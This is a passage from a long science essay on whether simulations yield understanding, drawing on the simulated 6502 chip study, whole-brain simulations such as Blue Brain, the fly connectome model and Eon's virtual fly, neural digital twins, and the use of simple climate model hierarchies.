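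Other methods might still succeed. The two researchers had not tried every existing one, as the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital that reported on the study, pointed out. They write that neuroscientists "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking", and they see the chip as a place to develop better approaches. They judged their results informally, by whether these resembled what an engineering student learns, so the study does not measure how far each method fell short.

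### Is a chip a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some of the audience loved it and others said he was attacking a straw man. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison between brains and processors "provocative, but misleading", and sees no reason to expect methods for understanding one to work on the other. Brains have a lot of redundancy, so one circuit can often take over when another fails. They also have no separate software and change their wiring as they learn, whereas a processor can run any number of programs on fixed wiring.

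SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) develops the point about software. Because the 6502 is a general-purpose machine, no part of its hardware is specific to a game. If brains worked like that, damaging one region would either stop everything or change nothing. But a century and a half of medical cases show that damage to particular regions often causes particular losses, such as the loss of speech. This is a good reason to think lesion studies are more informative about brains than about chips.

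Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should have made the chip easier to understand. The chip has one kind of component, while a brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. It also does the same thing every time and has far fewer modules. They add that finding where a function is located is only a first step towards understanding it. Brown had made this point with a story about a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers hit with a hammer. She finds that all the ones with no picture have a damaged video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary, but she still doesn't know how it makes a picture.

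The objection limits what we can conclude about brains from the study. It matters much less to the question of whether simulating a system explains it, because the system to be explained is then the chip itself. The researchers had a perfect simulation of the chip, and their analyses of it did not explain the chip.

### Better experiments

A more serious problem is that starting up a video game is a poor experiment for learning how a processor works. SelfAwarePatterns calls this a "mismatch between abstraction layers" and suggests testing how damage affects the chip's general abilities instead. Other critics would study one small behaviour at a time. The course website Neuro4ML gives the example of recording the transistors only while a player tries to move left.

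Jonas and Kording acknowledge that lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, or if they had controlled exactly which code it was running. They chose not to write such code because neuroscientists cannot do the equivalent with an animal. That was reasonable in a study of neuroscience methods, but it meant they did not use all the control a simulation allows. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about what a person could learn from a perfect copy with freely chosen experiments.

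In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests how such experiments might go. You would vary the voltages on one transistor until you knew how it worked, do the same with a few connected transistors to learn the logic gates, and then move on to circuits such as adders. With the wiring map, you could eventually piece together the whole hierarchy.

Trying every combination of inputs is practical for a small circuit. An adder for two bytes has 17 inputs, including one for a carried bit, so it has 131,072 possible combinations. At one combination per clock cycle, the simulator would test them all in a little over two minutes. But you would first have to know which transistors made up the adder, and then recognise addition in a table with 131,072 rows, which is easy only for people who already know how computers represent numbers.

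So the experimenter needs ideas about what to look for. Jonas and Kording say a better theory would have helped, because they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained any. They did know, but deliberately analysed the chip as if they didn't. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) goes further and argues that the study's real problem was the lack of a prior theory of which structures perform which roles. This seems largely right, but theory and data are harder to separate than the paper suggests, because people also get theories from experiments.

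### Later tests with known answers

Later researchers have mostly improved one method at a time. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the simulated 6502 to look for causes. To establish the true causes and effects, they disturbed each transistor that had distinct activity and noted which others changed within half a clock cycle. They then trained a neural network to recognise causal pairs from ordinary recordings, using pairs from one half of the chip's transistors, and tested it on pairs from the other half.

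They scored each method by average precision, which is close to 1 if the method ranks the true causal pairs first. In one typical stretch of recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, so random guessing would score under 0.01. Granger causality and simple correlation both averaged 0.13 on Donkey Kong, and the trained network averaged 0.48. The network did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders, although it had trained only on Donkey Kong.

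This large improvement confirms that the failure in 2017 was partly due to the particular methods used. But the network needed thousands of known causes to learn from, which neuroscientists seldom have. When Wang and Kording tried the approach on simulated brain scans, it did very well on most but poorly on some that differed greatly from its training examples.

A list of causal pairs is also far from an explanation, and the list changes over time. One transistor affected many others at one moment, but few or none at two earlier moments. Wang and Kording think this was partly because the processor was interacting with the chip that produces the television picture.

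Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied the lesion method to a network of 19 artificial neurons. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce the network, which played Space Invaders not very well but much better than chance. They then damaged its neurons and connections one at a time. Cutting a connection from one neuron back to itself did more harm than any other single lesion, yet removing that neuron along with all its connections did no harm.

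The neuron's output meant "do nothing", and its connection to itself kept its activity low. Removing only that connection let input from another neuron raise its activity until the player froze. Removing the whole neuron left the player working normally, because the player could no longer freeze in this way.

Single lesions hid this, so Fakhar and Hilgetag also removed neurons and connections in many combinations and calculated how much each one contributed on average. This average, called a Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint reward fairly. Even 19 neurons have over half a million possible combinations, so they sampled combinations at random. The neuron that had seemed unimportant now ranked first. To learn why it mattered, they still had to examine the activity of the neurons around it, and they say that Shapley values do not by themselves reveal mechanisms.

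*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using such networks more widely as test cases, since they resemble brains more than a processor does. But people often don't know how the networks work at an abstract level either, so they can only partly check a method's findings. Findings about the 6502 are easier to check because engineers know exactly what it does.

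### How engineers recover a chip's design

Engineers can work out what an unfamiliar chip does, sometimes from a wiring map alone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of this research, describes how they start with a list of logic gates and connections, then group the gates into registers, arithmetic circuits and other modules. Many of their methods rely on the fact that people usually design chips to treat every bit of a number in the same way, so the circuits for different bits should look alike. An eight-bit adder, for example, should contain eight similar circuits.

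After finding a module, engineers can compare it with a library of known designs. *CRESS* (2026) describes other steps, such as tracing the paths data takes and extracting the logic that controls them. The steps have no fixed order and depend heavily on the chip. At best, engineers recover the chip's function completely enough to check it formally, as its designers would.

This is the best evidence that the brain methods failed because of their own limits, and that the chip's wiring can be understood. The comparison isn't exact, because these engineers start with gates, while Jonas and Kording started one level lower, with transistors. But the engineers look for the right kind of thing. They assume that the chip has modules made of smaller modules, and they know what some of those modules look like.

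Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, explains that engineers use a hierarchy of descriptions because nobody can think about all the transistors in a large computer at once. Each description is more approximate than the one below, but engineers can translate between them because every level involves the same two kinds of process, carrying out instructions and reading or writing data. Averaging over transistors is a much cruder approximation because it treats them as interchangeable. It works for predicting how much heat a chip gives off but not for explaining what the chip computes, because that depends on exactly how each transistor connects to the others.

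Coward believes that brains have their own hierarchy, based on different processes, which would allow a similar kind of understanding. But Benster notes that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised in this way. Researchers who want to borrow the engineers' methods also lack a library of known parts. *Reverse Engineering the Fly Brain Using FlyCircuit Database* (2024) grouped similar neurons and found 17 potential modules in a fly's brain. The researchers could not look these modules up because little is known about what they should look like.

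## Have detailed brain simulations explained how brains work?

Jonas and Kording could analyse a perfect copy of the 6502 because others had already mapped every wire in it. Nobody has such a map of a mammal's brain, but some neuroscientists want to build the brain in a computer anyway and work out the missing parts as they go. In *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, Fan and Markram (2019) argue that this is the next phase of brain research, after philosophy, experiment and theory. Both worked at the Blue Brain Project, which Markram started in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne.

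### The case for building a copy

Fan and Markram think the rest of neuroscience is stuck. Experimenters have collected huge amounts of data, but each set covers one level of the brain, such as genes, cells or regions, and the sets do not fit together. Theorists deal with the complexity by leaving most of it out. Several of their models can fit the same data, and Fan and Markram ask whether all of them explain how the brain works.

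The builders of detailed brain simulations propose a digital copy that brings the scattered data together. No experiment is likely to measure every neuron, or every synapse, the contact through which one neuron signals to another. So they look for rules, such as which types of neuron tend to connect, and use them to predict what nobody has measured. Experimenters can then check some of the predictions. If the rules hold up, neuroscientists can ask how little they need to measure. Once the copy runs, they can also trace causes from molecules up to networks and behaviour, which is very hard to do in a living animal.

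A rule that correctly predicts millions of connections between neurons from a few measurements is far shorter than the wiring diagram, so whoever finds one has understood how a brain is put together. That is different from understanding how the brain works.

Fan and Markram also argue that we have no evidence that we can ignore any kind of interaction in the brain, so the only way to understand it at every level is to simulate them all. This is less convincing, because we also have no evidence that every kind of interaction matters to every question. Taken literally, the argument would rule out every brain simulation so far, since all of them leave something out.

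### What the Blue Brain Project produced

The project's best-known result is a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Markram and colleagues described it in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015). When they lowered the simulated calcium concentration around the neurons, the activity switched sharply from bursts, in which many neurons fired together, to irregular firing. Calcium makes synapses release their chemical signals more readily, so a burst of activity spreads easily when calcium is plentiful. *CORTEX* (2024), a paper about a later simulator, describes the project's cortex work as focused on the conditions under which neurons synchronise and how their shapes affect the network.

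Those are reasonable questions, and experiments on the simulation helped answer them. But this is far less than Markram promised in a 2009 talk, which was a digital human brain within ten years.

Blue Brain's virtual tissue fired sparsely and produced waves of activity that spread without any stimulus, as living brains do, and the project's researchers took this as encouraging. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac reviewed the project while it was still running. In *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021), he replies that other modellers had already seen such waves in large simulations, whatever level of biological detail they chose. If a crude model produces the same waves as a detailed one, the waves can't show that the details are right. The simulated microprocessor also produced brain-like rhythms, although it doesn't work like a cortex.

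Frégnac adds that the builders relied largely on measurements from slices of rodent brain at room temperature. They had no link between the simulated activity and anything an animal perceives or does, so they had little to check the tissue's function against.

He also draws on a review of the project's findings by Koch and Buice, who concluded that much of the detail was probably irrelevant to some of the main predictions. Some of the settings that control the network's excitability came from simple formulas for how synapses release signals. The calcium result looks like one of those predictions. If it is, a much smaller model might have shown the same switch and been easier to understand. In the project's defence, you may need a detailed model to find out which details you can drop, although the understanding then comes from dropping them.

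Frégnac describes how the project's goals shifted from simulating a whole brain to building atlases and databases for other neuroscientists. The goals of the Human Brain Project, a European programme that Markram helped to launch in 2013, shifted in the same way. Together the two projects secured more than a billion euros. The European programme finished in 2023, and EPFL closed Blue Brain at the end of 2024. Neither had simulated a human brain in anything like the promised detail. A non-profit organisation, the Open Brain Institute, took over Blue Brain's models and software.

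Nearly twenty years of building simulations produced no widely accepted account of what a piece of cortex computes. This is a bigger problem for the method than the missed deadline, which may just mean that the work was harder than Markram expected.

### A whole mouse cortex

Larger simulations have followed. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, announced that it and several Japanese partners had simulated an entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The simulation has about nine million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The program models each neuron as a branching tree of small compartments and calculates the voltage and flow of ions in each compartment.

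According to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), the program needed about 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, which is fast for so much detail. But at that speed, a ten-minute experiment would take more than five hours on a machine with 158,976 processing nodes, so few researchers will be able to run one whenever they have an idea.

The Allen Institute's announcement ends with the claim that "understanding the brain means, quite literally, being able to build one". This could mean that nobody understands a brain until they can build it, in which case the simulation is a step forward, though many more may remain. Or it could mean that anyone who can build a brain understands it, but Bonini's simulated firm is a counterexample.

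The simulation doesn't support the stronger reading. The institute's published film shows neurons firing in a simulated cortex at rest. The announcement presents Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and attention as things scientists can now study with the model, not as things they have explained. The researchers were more careful than the announcement. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called the work "a technical milestone". Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, called it "only the first step", a remark that also appears in the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

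Other teams have run bigger simulations, mostly with much simpler neurons. *CORTEX* lists one on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons, and one of a human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, nearly 4,000 times as many as in the mouse cortex.

Size is not the only obstacle. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, few enough to simulate on any laptop, and biologists have mapped almost all of their connections. Yet *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in 2026, still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

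### A fly brain made of simple units

The most informative whole-brain simulation so far may be one of the least detailed. In 2024 researchers published a connectome of the adult fruit fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a working simulation by treating every neuron as the same simple unit, called a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back towards a resting value, and it fires when the voltage gets high enough. Two equations describe it:

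- v′ = (g − (v − V₀)) / T
- g′ = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is receiving. T (20 milliseconds) sets how fast the voltage leaks away, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how fast the input fades. When another neuron fires, it raises g by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two if it is excitatory, or lowers g by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52. By these equations, a resting neuron will fire if a little over 160 excitatory synapses act on it at the same moment.

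The researchers counted the synapses in the connectome and used earlier predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit. They took almost every other number from previous studies. They were free to adjust only the 0.275.

The researchers began with feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons strongly enough, MN9 fired every time. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

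They also tested 106 types of neuron in living flies, using light to switch on one type at a time. In the simulation, 11 types had made MN9 fire, and 10 of these made real flies lift the proboscis. Of the 95 types that had no effect in the simulation, four made real flies lift it. The simulation's predictions were therefore 95 per cent correct, but always guessing "no movement" would have been 87 per cent correct, because only 14 of the 106 types made real flies lift the proboscis.

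Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. Without this set of 106, they report 84 per cent, which is probably a better measure of how well the model works.

Some individual predictions are more impressive than the percentages. One group of taste neurons responds to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to it. In the simulation, these neurons suppressed MN9, but only partly when the sugar signal was strong. When the researchers then activated these neurons in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar solution but still extended it towards strong solution.

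The simulation also helped to explain why two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae differ in their effect on a neuron that triggers grooming. In the simulation, only the first group strongly activated that neuron, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. The wiring map makes the difference puzzling because both groups connect to the neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78.

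Shiu and colleagues then found three neurons, probably inhibitory, that receive signals from the second group and send signals to the grooming neuron. When they silenced these three in the simulation, the second group could then activate the grooming neuron. So the second group seems to excite the grooming neuron directly and inhibit it indirectly, through these three. The researchers had not yet tested the indirect pathway in living flies, but it is a real explanation, short enough to remember, and they found it by experimenting on a simulation.

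This result supports the case for simulation neuroscience but undermines the claim that a simulation has to include everything. Shiu and colleagues left out the shapes of neurons, the slower chemical signals that adjust their behaviour, and whether the fly was hungry.

The failures show where the missing details matter. For example, activating a neuron type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but does nothing in the simulation. Phantom is probably inhibitory, so in the fly it may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron. In the simulation, all neurons are silent until stimulated, so Phantom has nothing to silence. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes simulations like this as copies of the wiring alone. Researchers have to assume how the neurons behave, and the simulations represent only one state of the brain, whereas chemical signals and learning keep changing a living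 brain.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He also gave caveats, including that the fly cannot form long-term memories. The 91 per cent matches the share of correct predictions in the earlier study, which used a brain model without a body. Eon's technical account, published two days later, gives no accuracy figure for the fly in the video.

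That account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes how the fly works. When virtual dust lands on its antennae or its legs touch sugar, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It runs the model for 15 milliseconds and reads the activity of a few neurons important for turning, walking forward, grooming and feeding. It passes these signals to the body, which moves, and the cycle repeats.

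Other researchers had built the simulated body, which has 87 joints. Existing control programs, trained to imitate real flies, could already make it walk, and Eon modified them only slightly. Eon reads just a few of the simulated brain's neurons, which it compares to a steering wheel, accelerator and brake, while a real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The team also chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the movement. The video shows activity in the visual system, but Eon admits that this is "somewhat decorative" because it hardly influences what the simulated fly does.

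Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that such a capable body can hide the brain model's failures. If the brain model sends a badly timed signal, the walking program may still turn it into a normal step. The foundation argues that even a random generator, or a model of another animal's brain, could produce what looks like fly behaviour in this set-up. The foundation exists to promote brain emulation, so its objection can't easily be put down to hostility to the goal.

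The objection is mostly right, because convincing movement doesn't require a copy of the fly's brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of a network trained on the movements of real flies.

The comparison with a random generator may go a little too far, because the real wiring probably did link tasting to eating. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connections, sugar almost never activated MN9, the neuron that starts feeding in Eon's fly. But a programmer could get the same link by writing "if there is sugar, eat", and the video would look much the same, so the video is very little evidence that the brain model works like a fly's brain.

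The foundation would instead compare activity inside the model with activity inside living flies, both when they are performing a task and when they are not. For example, it would check whether the model has the same internal compass as the flies.

Better maps will also help. In June 2026 *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* described a single connectome of the fly's brain and nerve cord. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord and has about 20,000 neurons. Eon's fly had no nerve cord, so modellers could use this map to try to replace its ready-made walking programs with simulated circuits.

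### Many mechanisms, one behaviour

Even if a simulated fly used its own circuits to walk perfectly, those circuits might not work the way a real fly's do. Prinz, Bucher and Marder demonstrated this problem in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004). They studied a small neural circuit in lobsters and crabs that moves part of the stomach rhythmically. In their simplified version, three neurons fire one after another in a repeating cycle.

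The researchers did not know the exact properties of the neurons or the strengths of the synapses, so they tried a wide range. They combined 150 sets of neurons with 135,000 sets of synapse strengths and simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits. About four million produced roughly the right sequence. Of these, 452,516 also matched the timing measured in real lobsters. Some of the matching circuits had almost identical rhythms even though their synapses and ion channels, the pores that let current into a neuron, had very different strengths.

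A modeller who adjusted one simulation until it matched the lobster's rhythm and then stopped could not have known that hundreds of thousands of other circuits worked just as well. If they had explained the rhythm by a strong synapse in their simulation, they might have been wrong about the lobster. A larger simulation has many more values to adjust, so this problem is likely to get worse unless experiments determine those values.

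The same ambiguity affects single neurons. Frégnac notes that in recordings from living animals, different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can produce the same pattern of spikes. A neuron may be silent because nothing is exciting it, or because inhibition is cancelling the excitation. Someone who compares only the spikes can't tell these cases apart, but the neurons would respond very differently if a drug blocked the inhibition.

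Prinz and her colleagues suggested that healthy animals may also differ a lot in these values. In that case, no single set of numbers explains the rhythm, even in lobsters. A good explanation would include what the working circuits have in common and why the broken ones fail.

The finding that so many mechanisms can produce one rhythm counts in favour of simulation as well as against it. The researchers discovered this by simulating 20 million versions of the circuit, which they could not have tested in real lobsters. Running every case was only practical because the circuit had three neurons.

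*An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins*, published in 2026, makes use of the variety. The researchers build many different models of a part of the rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. All the models are consistent with the available data, and none is tuned to the activity the researchers want to explain. They then look for an intervention, such as a drug, that has a similar, measurable effect in all the models, and try it in living animals. A prediction that holds across all the models doesn't depend on which of them is right, so it is a better guide to the animal than one from a single preferred model.

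### Networks trained to imitate brain tissue

Another approach is to record how neurons respond to pictures or films, then train an artificial neural network to predict the responses without copying the brain's parts. Researchers often call the trained network a digital twin.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built a foundation model of the parts of the mouse brain that process vision. A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data and then adapted to new cases. They trained theirs on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural films. They then froze the central part of the network and fitted the rest to new mice.

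They measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, scaled so that a perfect model would score 1 despite the noise in the recordings. Networks with the shared central part needed less than 30 minutes of film for each new mouse to reach a typical score of 0.65, while networks trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour.

The twin also predicted responses to moving dots, flashing spots and other artificial patterns that were not in its training data. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Among the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preference for one angle, the angle measured in the twin typically differed from the one measured in the mouse by only 4 degrees.

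The network predicts well, but its layers and connections don't correspond to those of the cortex, and training set their values to whatever gave accurate predictions. So the researchers have replaced one system they don't understand with another. The network is easier to experiment on, because they can show it any picture as often as they like and it doesn't get tired as a mouse does. Wang and colleagues describe the possible experiments as "essentially unlimited".

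Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, show what people can learn this way. They wanted to know how much an image can change before a neuron stops responding strongly to it. On the first day they showed mice 5,100 natural images and recorded the neurons' responses. Overnight they trained a separate network to predict those responses. They then used the network to create the image that would excite each neuron most, and 20 others that looked as different from one another as possible but still produced at least 85 per cent of the maximum response in the network.

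Many neurons responded differently in two areas of their part of the visual field. In one area, a neuron responded only to a fixed pattern, and in the other, it responded to almost any piece of a particular texture. The researchers think such neurons could help a mouse find the edges of objects, where one texture meets another.

The next day they showed the new images to the same mice. In 500 neurons from eight animals, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image. This was somewhat less than they had predicted using the twin, but far more than the control images produced.

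They would have struggled to find this pattern without a twin. They also searched 41 million pieces of natural images and found that only 0.006 per cent reached the 85 per cent mark in the twin. Showing all 41 million to a live mouse, at the speed they used, would have taken more than a year without a break.

The finding shows what these neurons respond to and perhaps what they are for. In Marr's terms, we learn something about the problem the neurons help to solve, but much less about the parts that solve it. You could now predict, without a computer, that sliding the texture across its half of the field would hardly affect a neuron's response, but that changing the pattern in the other half would affect it.

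To learn how the circuit produces this behaviour, Ding and colleagues used data from a mouse whose cortex other researchers had recorded and mapped. Using the foundation model, they found that neurons generally tolerated more variation than the neurons that sent them signals. That suggests the tolerance builds up from one neuron to the next, but it doesn't explain how the two halves arise.

Researchers also need to check that a twin's discoveries are not artefacts of the network. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that the foundation model tends to place the area a neuron responds to closer to the centre of the screen than standard measurements do. The researchers could not tell whether the network was biased or the standard method was flawed, but their main results held either way. The main limitation reported in *Dual-feature selectivity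 enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* is that its conclusions rely heavily on digital twins rather than direct experiments. The researchers repeated their analysis on a second model, which helps, but two networks trained in similar ways could share an error.

Confirming findings in living brains may soon become the slowest part of the work. *Braintree* (Deb, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that can choose a hypothesis test, create the images, run the experiment on models of the human visual cortex, analyse the results and design the next test. Such agents could produce candidate findings much faster than anyone can confirm them.

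## Why do climate scientists keep simple models beside their most realistic ones?

Neuroscientists can check a discovery made in a digital twin against living mice, but climate scientists have only one Earth and can observe only one history of it. *Are General Circulation Models Obsolete?* (Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated Earths as the only way to explore other histories the planet might have had. A general circulation model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and calculates, step by step, how air, water and heat move between them. In 2022 a typical model had boxes about 50 kilometres wide, compared with 500 kilometres in a pioneering model of 1975, and needed about three million steps to simulate a century. Yet some of the scientists who build these models also study simpler, imaginary planets with no clouds, no continents or no water.

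### The gap between simulation and understanding

In 1960 Lorenz imagined a perfect simulation of a hurricane. He wrote that people might still ask why the hurricane formed. The answer that the laws of physics required it might not satisfy them, because they knew that before they ran the program. The passage appears in Parker's *Simulation and Understanding in the Study of Weather and Climate*, a philosopher's account of what simulation has done for weather and climate science.

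In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), the climate scientist Isaac Held proposed a research programme to address this worry. He worked at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Princeton that builds some of the leading models. He argued that these models were improving, but that nobody understood them as systems in their own right.

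Held takes seriously the argument that modellers might never need to understand a whole model if they could split it into parts and test each one alone. That works for radiation passing through clear air. Modellers check the climate model's quick calculation against a far more detailed one based on laboratory measurements, and update the model when the measurements improve.

It does not work for convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces thunderstorms. Storm clouds are smaller than the model's grid boxes, so the model needs a parameterisation, a formula that estimates their combined effect from the average conditions in each box. Several large observing campaigns had failed to settle which formula was best. So modellers try ideas based on experience or taste, and the improvements often come from luck. Held calls this engineering, "or even tinkering", and insists he means no insult.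 But it leads models at different centres to develop in different directions.

Understanding a model's errors would make the search for improvements less random. For example, some models exaggerate a double band of tropical rain in the eastern Pacific. If modellers knew which aspect of their convection formula caused this, they would know what to change. They could also see why another centre's model does better without converting one model into the other piece by piece.

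Well-tested components can behave unexpectedly when they are combined. Balaji and colleagues report that when developers at Held's laboratory assembled one of their models, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the simulated planet more than they had expected from their work on the components. The cause of such a surprise is hard to trace. A climate-model user remarks in the blog post *Cultures of simulations vs. cultures of calculations revisited* that it is basically impossible for one person or a small group to know a modern model in detail.

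### One ingredient at a time

Held's remedy is a model hierarchy, a set of models ranging from very simple to very detailed. Scientists can use it to see how the behaviour changes as they add or remove each source of complexity.

Held borrows the idea from biology. Biologists have made steady progress on human cells partly because they can also study bacteria, fruit flies and mice. These organisms are related by evolution, so much of what biologists learn from a bacterium also applies to more complicated organisms. Biologists also concentrate on a few species instead of each studying a different one. There is no natural series of simpler Earths, so climate scientists must build them and then persuade their colleagues to study the same ones. Held's candidate for the climate equivalent of *E. coli* is a 1956 model of an atmosphere with only two layers and no water vapour.

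His worked example is a more complex model. Water affects the atmosphere in two main ways. It heats the air when it condenses, and water vapour and clouds change how radiation passes through. Dargan Frierson and his colleagues built a model that includes only the heating. Its radiation depends on temperature alone, it has no clouds, and its surface is the same everywhere. They ran it with three treatments of convection, and each produced a clearly different pattern of tropical rain.

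If two full models had produced different rain, it would have been much harder to say why. Suppose they differ in 20 components. Any one of these or any combination of them could be responsible, and there are over a million possibilities. In the simple model, only the treatment of convection had changed, so that must have caused the difference. The effect of clouds on radiation can't have contributed, because the model has no clouds. Held left open which aspect of the three treatments mattered, but that is a much smaller question, and researchers can tackle it in the same way, by changing one aspect at a time.

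Removing a process from a model can be just as informative. Held's slides for a 2016 workshop, *Simulation vs. understanding*, include a simulated planet where water travels with the wind and falls as rain but doesn't affect the air's motion. If a rain pattern appears both there and on a simulated planet with ordinary water, the heat from condensation can't be essential to it.

This resembles the experiment in which Jonas and Kording disabled the 6502's transistors one at a time, without testing an idea about the chip, and learned little. But physicists choose which part to switch off based on what they already know. They know what condensation does to a parcel of air, so they are testing an idea about the atmosphere when they switch off the heating it causes.

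The main doubt about model hierarchies is whether lessons from the simple models still apply to the more complex ones. Katzav and Parker (2015), in *The future of climate modeling*, point out that this kind of failure also occurs in biology. How a cell assembles a protein doesn't fully explain the protein's folded shape, because other proteins around it help it fold. Similarly, a lesson from a cloudless planet may stop being true once clouds and temperature affect each other, and scientists can only find out by adding clouds to the model.

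Katzav and Parker also note that people can use conservation laws to understand parts of the climate without building up from simpler models. For example, the tropics absorb more heat than they lose, and the poles lose more than they absorb. The atmosphere and ocean must therefore carry heat towards the poles, whatever the winds and currents look like.

Together, these two points weaken Held's claim that there are "no alternatives" to hierarchies, but neither refutes him. He also makes the practical argument that simple models last. He expected the global warming simulations of 2005 to be of only historical interest once models could represent storms directly, but thought a simple model that captures only one source of complexity could still be useful to later generations. By 2016 he hoped that the full models would become the top level of a hierarchy, and his second slide changed the "vs."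 in the title to "AND".

Climate scientists have followed his advice only to a limited extent, according to Parker. As computers grew faster and more people wanted predictions, modellers put most of their effort into adding detail. That may be an inefficient way to improve understanding. Katzav and Parker estimate that work on model hierarchies would improve understanding significantly at little extra cost. Building global models with boxes one kilometre wide would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they found it difficult to say how such models would affect understanding.

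### What scientists have learned from simulations

Parker's defence of simulation starts with the situation before computers. Meteorologists had equations they believed described the atmosphere but could hardly use them. Lewis Fry Richardson, who published his attempt in 1922, took more than a month to calculate a six-hour forecast for a small region by hand, and the result was wildly unrealistic. Computers let scientists find out what their theories implied.

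Simulations can stand in for observations that nobody can make. A supercell is a rotating thunderstorm that may produce tornadoes, so carrying instruments into one is dangerous. In the early 1980s scientists simulated supercells, which let them examine the wind, temperature and rain at every point inside. From this they developed an explanation of why such storms tend to drift to the right of the average wind around them. They treated such explanations as possibilities until they could check them against real storms. By 2002 scientists had accepted some of them, while others were still uncertain. According to a review that year, scientists probably never could have reached some of the conclusions from observations or theory alone.

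Scientists also use simulations to test whether a certain set of causes is enough to produce a phenomenon. They build a model with only those causes and see whether the phenomenon appears. In the 1950s simple models produced travelling low-pressure systems much like those that bring bad weather to Europe and North America. The meteorologist Jule Charney concluded that he and his colleagues had found the actual cause. Parker thinks he went too far, because they had not tested the rival explanations.

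She applies the same reasoning to recent warming. When modellers include only natural influences, such as volcanoes and changes in the Sun, their simulations do not warm as the Earth did in the second half of the twentieth century. When they add greenhouse gases and other human influences, the simulations roughly match the record. This is evidence that the combined influences are enough to explain the warming. To conclude that the human influences are necessary, scientists must also assume that they have not overlooked an important natural cause and that the models represent the known ones well enough.

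Finally, scientists can experiment on the model. They can make its mountains more realistic, for instance, and see whether that changes the rainfall over the United States. They explore a hierarchy of models in the same way, so Parker's defence fits Held's argument better than it might seem. She finds it hard to see how people could understand the climate system in any other way, given the limits of the human mind. In all her examples, scientists learned by comparing runs or by looking for something in particular, and they learned little from a realistic result alone.

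Every parameterisation contains numbers that theory and measurement do not fully determine, such as how quickly a rising cloud mixes with the air around it. Modellers calibrate the model by adjusting these numbers until the results fit observations. Balaji and colleagues argue that calibration is also a source of understanding, because it is how a team learns what happens to one part of the model when they change another. Many people regard calibration with suspicion, as Starbuck did in his own field.

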